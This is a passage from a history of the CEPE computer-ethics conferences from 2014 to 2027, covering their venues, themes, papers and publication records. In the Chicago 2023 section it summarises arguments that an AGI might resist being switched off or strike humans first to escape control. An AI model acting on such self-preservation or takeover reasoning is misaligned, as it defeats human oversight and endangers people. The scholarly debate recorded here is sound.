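CEPE shared its next three conferences with other series. The first, in Paris in 2014, consisted of two consecutive conferences, CEPE and ETHICOMP. Hamon (2013) circulated both calls for papers in *Appel*. CEPE was to meet on 23–25 June, with the theme "Well-Being, Flourishing, and ICTs", and ETHICOMP on 25–27 June, with the theme "Liberty and Security in an Age of ICTs". They shared an organising committee and a host, CERNA, a French commission on the ethics of research in digital technology. Authors submitted to one conference or the other, and the two programmes overlapped for a day on gender and technology.

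Later notices give different dates. CEPE's *Deadline extension* lists CEPE for 25–27 June, the days first planned for ETHICOMP, while INSEIT's *Events* lists 22–27 June for the whole event. The plan may have changed, or someone may have copied the wrong dates.

The CEPE theme was close to Vallor's subject. The organisers traced the theme to Norbert Wiener, whose 1950 book judged computers by whether they helped people to flourish, and human flourishing is also the central question of virtue ethics. Charles Ess, INSEIT's president, chaired the conference. He has since become pessimistic, and expects AI systems such as large language models to undermine people's opportunities to acquire and practise virtues.

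In June 2015 the philosopher Tom Powers hosted a joint meeting of CEPE and IACAP at the University of Delaware. This time the conference had a single main track, with separate symposia on narrower subjects. IACAP (2015) invited topics well beyond ethics, including artificial life, the metaphysics of computing and the use of computer models in science. CEPE-IACAP announced Vallor and Frances Grodzinsky as INSEIT's invited speakers. Deborah Johnson also spoke, as that year's winner of the Weizenbaum Award.

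CEPE and ETHICOMP met jointly again in Turin on 5–8 June 2017, with the theme "Values in Emerging Science and Technology". INSEIT names Richard Volkman as chair for ETHICOMP and Philip Brey as chair for CEPE. INSEIT's list of conferences gives the venue as the Polytechnic of Turin, but the conference's own website, *Ethicomp/CEPE 2017*, gives it as the University of Turin, which is more likely to be right. Unlike the Paris meeting, this one had one theme and one call for papers. Referees read abstracts of 1,000 to 1,500 words without knowing who had written them.

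The organisers gave a different reason for each joint conference. For Paris, they said that a partnership would support the mission of each series and encourage collaborative research. That reason could justify almost any joint conference. For Delaware, they said that the problems had become so complex and interwoven that solving them required several disciplines. Their reason for Turin was the most concrete, that many people belonged to both communities. The organisers did not mention money or attendance in any of these calls.

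The reason given for Turin probably largely explains all three joint meetings. Mariarosaria Taddeo, for example, had been one of INSEIT's first fellows in 2008, and was president of IACAP when it met with CEPE in 2015. Stahl and Ess also note that many people took part in all three series. Holding several joint meetings in a row was at least partly deliberate, since in March 2015, three months before the Delaware conference, INSEIT was already looking for a host for the 2017 conference with ETHICOMP.

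### How the three series differ

| | IACAP | ETHICOMP | CEPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First conference** | 1986 | 1995 | 1997 |
| **Origin** | Philosophers' work on logic and on teaching it by computer | A meeting that Terrell Ward Bynum and Simon Rogerson called in Leicester | Jeroen van den Hoven's meeting in Rotterdam |
| **Participants** | Mainly academics interested in computing and philosophy | Academics from many disciplines, and computing professionals | Mainly philosophers and computer scientists at universities |
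| **Scope** | Philosophy of computing in general, including AI and cognitive science | Ethical and social effects of computing, with an emphasis on practice | Ethics of computing, with an emphasis on philosophy |

The comparison relies mostly on Stahl and Ess, who chaired ETHICOMP's 2014 and 2015 conferences and were writing to celebrate its twentieth anniversary. They describe ETHICOMP as unusually welcoming to newcomers and say its members want their work to make a practical difference, though they admit it is debatable how often it has.

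The papers in their anniversary issue illustrate this. One team studied why Australian computing professionals behave unethically. An ethicist and a computer scientist worked out how researchers should handle data collected from a file-sharing site. Another author reviewed the literature on how disability affects internet use. But the issue also includes a speculative paper on linking brains by computer, which would have suited CEPE equally well.

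Stahl and Ess add that CEPE and IACAP cover a wider range of subjects than ETHICOMP, including logic and social robotics. The organisers of the Turin conference, however, called CEPE "more narrowly focused" than ETHICOMP. The organisers' description fits CEPE better, because the wider range Stahl and Ess describe is mostly IACAP's, and ETHICOMP is broader than CEPE in its methods and in the people it attracts.

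The Turin programme included both styles of work. In a talk listed in CEPE/ETHICOMP's *Program for Wednesday, June 7th* (2017), Wade Robison showed how much easier electronic communication had made each of the four ways of invading privacy that American law recognises, such as intrusion and disclosure, and looked for what they have in common. CEPE/ETHICOMP's *Program for Thursday, June 8th* (2017) included a study, based on questionnaires and interviews, of how acceptable Japanese students found wearable and implanted devices that enhance human abilities. Robison's talk is typical of CEPE and the Japanese study is typical of ETHICOMP, but the same person could attend both.

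ETHICOMP may not have been much larger than CEPE. According to the call for hosts of the Paris meeting in early 2013, ETHICOMP had included over 900 papers at 12 conferences, but ETHICOMP's own call that October gave a total of over 600. These totals imply about 45 to 75 papers a conference, compared with 48 at CEPE's meeting in Twente.

### Norfolk, 2019

CEPE met on its own again at Old Dominion University in Norfolk, Virginia, on 28–30 May 2019. The theme was "Risk & Cybersecurity". Dylan Wittkower edited the proceedings, which the university published in its open online repository. CEPE shared its 2021 conference with IACAP.

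The proceedings contain fifteen papers. At least seven concern AI, robots or algorithms, on subjects including algorithmic bias, companion robots, Confucian robot ethics, and the right to have a human intervene in an automated decision. Another four are about privacy or what people can infer from personal data. The official theme had little visible influence, since only one title contains "risk" and none contains "cybersecurity".

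Jason Borenstein, Joseph Herkert and Keith Miller wrote about the tension between the safety of people inside a self-driving car and that of people outside it. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car, braking as hard as possible best protects the cyclist, but it may injure the passengers or cause the vehicle behind to hit them. Braking more gently protects the passengers but puts the cyclist at greater risk.

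A human driver has to react in an instant, and most of us would forgive a bad choice made in panic. The engineers of a self-driving car have months to decide, and their choice applies to every car that runs the software. They also have a commercial reason to favour the passengers, who pay for the car, over cyclists and pedestrians.

The conflict between protecting a car's occupants and protecting other people is older than self-driving cars. For decades, people have bought heavy cars because they protect their occupants better in a collision, although they also do more damage to whatever they hit. In the terms of the uniqueness debate, the self-driving version looks like Johnson's new species of a familiar moral issue. It is also a policy vacuum in Moor's sense, because traffic law developed around drivers who decide on the spot and provides much less guidance on how to weigh injuries in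 advance.

A rule that gave everyone's injuries equal weight would be easy to defend, but it might lead to more deaths than a rule that slightly favoured passengers. This could happen if self-driving cars were safer overall than human drivers and the equal-weight rule put people off buying them. That possibility is a reason to find out how buyers would behave before settling on a rule, but it does not show that a passenger's life is worth more than a cyclist's.

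Miller also wrote a paper with Marty Wolf and Grodzinsky on responsibility for the uses of "downstream" software, which other people build on a developer's work. The same issue arises when a carmaker uses self-driving software that another company wrote.

### What each form of publication preserves

By 2019 CEPE's papers had appeared in printed proceedings, in journal issues and online. A printed volume can collect most of a conference's papers, but few libraries own these volumes, so later readers often have to rely on catalogue records and citations. These conflict for the Rotterdam conference and are scarce for the Lancaster one.

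Journal articles are much easier to find, and their authors have usually had time to revise them. But a journal issue contains only a few of a conference's papers, and these are sometimes unrepresentative. Before the Lisbon conference, the organisers planned to invite keynote speakers, the winner of the Weizenbaum Award and the chairs of panels and tracks to submit to *Philosophy & Technology*. They would direct the best of the other papers to *Ethics and Information Technology*. If they kept to this plan, the six papers in the special issue represent CEPE's senior members better than the conference as a whole. Readers also had to wait nineteen months after the conference for the editorial.

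The Norfolk proceedings avoid most of these problems, because one page lists all fifteen titles and anyone can read the papers without a subscription. They may still omit talks that speakers saved for a journal or never wrote up.

A conference programme is better for finding out who spoke, although the one for Turin lists the speaker on the Japanese study as "unknown". The Turin programme is still online with its abstracts, but an abstract rarely contains enough of an argument to judge it. The full papers from Turin are also harder to trace. For instance, the participant who wrote Horizon CDT's *ETHICOMP/CEPE 2017* (2017) published a paper from the session on cities in a new journal called *Orbit*.

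Online records last only as long as someone maintains them, so a university repository is probably safer than a website built for a single conference. The web address INSEIT still gives for the Turin meeting is only the home page of De Montfort University in Leicester.

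## Artificial intelligence as the main theme, 2021–2027

### An online conference, 2021

About half of the Norfolk papers dealt with AI, robots or algorithms, even though the official theme was cybersecurity. INSEIT's *Call for Abstracts CEPE/IACAP Joint Conference 2021* (2020) announced the next conference as a joint meeting with IACAP in Hamburg, with the theme "The Philosophy and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence". The conference took place on the planned dates, 5–9 July 2021, but entirely on Zoom, presumably because of the pandemic.

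Judith Simon's research group at the University of Hamburg organised the 2021 joint CEPE/IACAP conference. According to the University of Hamburg's *CEPE/IACAP 2021* (2021), attendance was free because a payment system would have cost more than it was worth. In June the organisers expected 91 papers and five panels, and more than 170 contributors had registered. The final programme, the University of Hamburg's *CEPE/IACAP Joint Conference 2021* (2021), lists 87 papers. That is nearly twice as many as at the 2005 conference in Twente, but two associations contributed to the 2021 total.

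The organisers wrote in their announcement that debates about "strong AI", meaning machines with general intelligence, tend to swing between utopia and nightmare. They thought existing systems, such as facial recognition and crime prediction, raised more pressing questions. Most of the programme fits this view, with sessions on privacy, discrimination, medicine, warfare and regulation. But in the first session, on the risks of AI, Vincent Müller asked whether the claim that AI threatens human existence is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

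Three of the five keynote speakers talked about data or privacy. Sabina Leonelli spoke on data science in the pandemic, Carissa Véliz on ending the trade in personal data, and Helen Nissenbaum on her theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its context. Linnet Taylor spoke on responsibility in computing.

The fifth speaker was Rafael Capurro, a winner of INSEIT's Weizenbaum Award, who talked about Weizenbaum. The abstract, in the University of Hamburg's *Keynote on July 8, 2021* (2021), calls Weizenbaum a *parrhesiastes*, Greek for someone who tells the truth at their own risk. Weizenbaum criticised his own field, and even the title of his 1976 book provoked colleagues at Stanford. Capurro thought Weizenbaum could teach people to see through today's talk of "higher intelligences", which he compared to gnosis, or secret religious knowledge. FIfF (2022), a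 German association of computing professionals, printed the talk in its magazine for Weizenbaum's centenary.

A speaker whose courage shows that they are sincere can still be wrong. Capurro recognised this and took up Michel Foucault's question of how such a speaker can know that their beliefs are true. The comparison with religion has a similar limit. Some people may well have a religious attitude to machine intelligence, but that is not evidence about what machines will be able to do.

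Björn Lundgren's talk on privacy took the opposite approach to Brey's disclosive ethics, which starts from a loose definition and leaves theory until later. According to the abstract in the University of Hamburg's *Report of Contributions*, philosophers must decide whether privacy is a value before they define it. If they define it neutrally, as other people's lack of access to information about a person, it is an open question whether more privacy is better. Lundgren thinks that privacy is a value and that less of it is always worse than more, although other values may outweigh it.

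A castaway alone on an island looks like a counterexample, because he has complete privacy and would gladly give it up. Lundgren could reply that the castaway values company more than the privacy he would lose. This reply saves the claim, but it could explain away any other counterexample just as easily.

Simon, Gernot Rieder and Jason Branford later wrote the introduction to a collection of thirteen articles from the conference in the journal *Digital Society*. The University of Hamburg's *Ethics in IT* (2024) announced the introduction in February 2024, more than two and a half years after the conference. The collection has about one article for every seven papers on the programme. Its four groups of articles cover democracy and regulation, privacy, responsibility and inclusion in the design of AI, and criticism of AI ethics.

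### Chicago, 2023

The 2023 conference met at the Illinois Institute of Technology on 16–18 May, with the theme "Human-AI Interaction and the Future: Values, Responsibilities, and Freedoms". A separate online conference followed on 24–25 May, and one of its sessions was held at a convenient time for participants in Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

Abstracts were due in mid-November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which probably explains why only two titles in the proceedings mention large language models. In one of these papers, Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis argued that it no longer matters much whether people can tell a machine's writing from a person's. Their reason, according to the programme (Illinois Institute of Technology, *CEPE 2023*, 2023), is that users who know they are talking to a machine still come to treat it as they would a person, and it affects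 them emotionally and morally. If so, a label saying "this is a machine" does not protect users enough.

Nissenbaum gave a keynote on what, if anything, is wrong with making people "machine-readable". She and Daniel Howe had earlier defended AdNauseam, a tool that makes the data advertisers collect less reliable, arguing that nobody has a duty to help advertisers classify them. In her new work with Solon Barocas and Margot Hanley, she examines whether that objection applies to all machine reading or only some. They compare systems that read people in different ways and look for the features that matter morally. For instance, a passport gate and an advertising network both read people, but a traveller knows what the gate is for.

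In the other keynote, Brey predicted that much of the internet would become a "metaverse" in the near future, a network of lasting virtual worlds that people enter through avatars. Privacy would then cover a person's virtual body and surroundings as well as their data, and moral concepts would need rethinking. The prediction has not come true so far, since most people still use the internet through ordinary pages and apps. Brey's case for starting early therefore has the same weakness as the nanotechnology forecast at Twente.

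In a paper on sexual harassment in virtual reality that did not rely on forecasts, Erick Ramirez and three colleagues distinguished three kinds: harassment that works the same way everywhere, harassment that takes a new form in virtual worlds, and harassment that only the new technology makes possible. Classifying acts this way is more useful to the uniqueness debate than asking whether a whole field is new, because the answer can differ from one act to the next.

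Shervin Mirzaeighazi and Jakob Stenseke addressed a problem that Floridi and Sanders had raised at Dartmouth, whether an autonomous machine can do harm for which nobody is responsible. Philosophers now call this a "responsibility gap". Their abstract, in the Illinois Institute of Technology's programme for the online conference, starts from the principle that only those who can recognise other people's freedom may have freedom of their own. They argue that machines cannot do this, so a user can only lend a machine their own right to act. No gap arises, because the user accepts responsibility by lending that right, before the machine does anything.

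Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reject the objection that manufacturers would take less care if users got the blame. They argue that companies would have more reason to make safe machines, presumably because users would refuse to buy dangerous ones. This holds only if buyers can tell which machines are dangerous. The travel agents who used SABRE could not easily see that it favoured American Airlines, so blaming them would have done little to make the airline remove the bias.

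Wolfhart Totschnig argued that Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others worry too much about accidents in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) misinterprets its goal and destroys us incidentally. Totschnig thought they had neglected the possibility that an AGI would see us as a threat and attack deliberately. If people and an AGI can each destroy the other, both have a reason to strike first, so attempts to control the AGI might start the war that people fear.

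The charge of neglect is overstated. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom, both of whom Totschnig names, had already argued that an AGI with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people switching it off. Totschnig's warning about control is more interesting, but its force depends on whether an AGI would leave people alone if they did not threaten it. If it wanted the same land and energy as people do, giving up control would leave people defenceless and would not remove the conflict.

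In *The Overdemandingness of AI Ethics*, Dwyer (2023) came close to reopening the uniqueness debate. Dwyer argued that ethicists apply concepts designed for human conduct to AI, and so hold it to higher standards than people hold each other to. AI's greater power might justify the higher standards, but Dwyer questioned why ethicists would then use concepts designed for less powerful beings. Dwyer recommended extending the old concepts and perhaps devising new ones, much as Maner had recommended for software.

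This moves too quickly. We already hold surgeons to higher standards than their patients, and the ordinary concept of negligence is enough to explain why.

INSEIT's *CEPE 2023, May 16-18, Illinois Institute of Technology, Chicago, USA* mentions a plan to publish the proceedings with the Association for Computing Machinery. The institute's library put a collection online on 10 May, six days before the conference opened, so authors could not revise their contributions in response to the discussion. The collection's contents page, the International Conference on Computer Ethics' *Vol. 1 No. 1 (2023)*, lists 64 items from the Chicago and online meetings. That is over four times as many as the Norfolk proceedings contain, but full papers were optional, and Dwyer's contribution is an extended abstract.

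### Rome, 2025

CEPE met next at the University of Rome Tor Vergata on 24–26 September 2025, with the theme "Artificial Intelligence: Normative Implications and Philosophical Challenges". Bottis (2024) announced that INSEIT's board had approved a proposal from Antonio Marturano, who had co-edited the Lancaster proceedings in 2001. Marturano organised the meeting with Marco Innamorati.

The University of Rome Tor Vergata's *Keynote speakers* gives biographies of the moral philosopher Mario De Caro, the media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove, and Frances Grodzinsky, the latest winner of the Weizenbaum Award, but no titles for their talks. The university's *CEPE 2025 Provisional Conference Schedule* has slots for about eighty other talks but lists most speakers by surname alone. The few subjects it names include the history of AI, its effects on work and its role in geopolitics, all for a doctoral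 symposium in Italian. Grodzinsky was also to take part in a workshop on whether AI leads to freedom or dystopia.

The University of Rome Tor Vergata's call for CEPE 2025 limited papers to 3,000 words, compared with 5,000–7,000 in Chicago. Only authors who wanted to publish in a journal had to write a full paper. The organisers planned a book of abstracts and special issues of several journals, including the *International Review of Information Ethics*, which Capurro used to edit.

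### Plans for Turku, 2027

The next conference is scheduled for 26–28 May 2027 at the University of Turku, with the theme "Ethics and Artificial Intelligence" and Kai Kimppa as chair. Abstracts, papers and panel proposals are due by 31 December 2026. The University of Turku's *Call for Papers* sets a limit of 5,000 words, excluding the bibliography, and specifies double-blind review. The organisers will notify authors by 31 January, and those hoping to publish in a journal must send a full paper by 15 March. The University of Turku's *Programme* is still a placeholder and lists no keynote speaker.

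Two of the topics in the University of Turku's *CEPE 2027* concern the field's history: "Lessons from the history of computer ethics" and "What new ICT ethicists should read about old ICT ethicists". The Chicago papers suggest that this history could be useful, because authors who know the older debates can start from the objections instead of rediscovering them. Dwyer's question was close to Maner's, and Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke were working on a problem that Floridi and Sanders had discussed more than twenty years earlier.

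### What the calls for papers can show

The call for the 2009 Corfu meeting, which INSEIT published in its newsletter, listed eleven groups of topics. Only the last named artificial intelligence, alongside artificial agents, embedded systems and artificial life. In the 2027 call, ten of the 23 topics name AI. Between those years, the Chicago call had a larger share of AI topics than the 2009 call but a smaller share than the 2027 call, and the Rome call had the largest share of the four.

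| Conference | Topics in the call | Topics that name AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu, 2009 | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| Chicago, 2023 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Rome, 2025 | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| Turku, 2027 | 23 | 10 | 43% |

The share of AI topics in the Turku call is nearly five times the share in the Corfu call, so organisers now invite far more work on AI. The Turku share is still well below Rome's, partly because the Turku organisers added topics on history and on ethics across cultures. Some of the drop is only a change in wording. "Algorithmic bias and fairness in AI systems" in the Rome call counts as an AI topic, but "Algorithmic bias and algorithmic ethics" in the Turku call does not.

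These figures cannot show what people submitted or presented. All four calls were open to other subjects, and at Norfolk the official theme had little visible influence on the papers. The Chicago call can be checked against the proceedings, where 24 of the 64 titles (38%) name AI, fairly close to the 31% in the call. The 38% understates the interest in AI, because other papers deal with deepfakes, self-driving cars and chatbots without using the term.

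### The series' present position

CEPE has met every second year since 2015 and depends on INSEIT to do so. The society's board chose Rome as a venue, and authors send submissions for Turku to the INSEIT director's address. INSEIT in turn depends on Information: History, Regulation and Culture (IHRC), a research team at the Ionian University in Corfu. IHRC is a named collaborator for the Turku conference, as it was for Chicago and Rome. INSEIT's *News* (2026) lists the team's postal address as the society's. Maria Bottis, who organised the Corfu conference, works at the university and directs both INSEIT and its newsletter.

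This gives the series a stable home between conferences, which it lacked before 2001, but it also leaves the work to a few people. If Bottis retired or the university withdrew its support, INSEIT would have to find another base. The society's leadership also changes slowly. Keith Miller, a mentor in the first Fellows programme, was already president in 2021, and members re-elected him in 2025. The society still recruits younger scholars. It held a special session for its fellows in Rome and has brought back the Fellows programme for 2026–2027.

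Another conference, ETHICOMP, falls close to CEPE in both 2025 and 2027. IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, reports that ETHICOMP met in Lisbon on 17–19 September 2025, five days before the Rome conference, and that many of its sessions were about AI. In 2027 CEPE comes first, ending in Turku on 28 May, and Maastricht University's *ETHICOMP 2027* announces that conference for 2–4 June.

The two series share organisers as well as a subject. Kimppa co-edited the *Proceedings of the ETHICOMP 2022*, which the University of Turku published, and Katleen Gabriels, who sits on INSEIT's board, works at Maastricht. Someone from Australia or the United States can attend both on one trip. But a researcher with one paper and a small travel budget has to choose, and because AI is prominent at both, the subject alone gives little reason to prefer CEPE.
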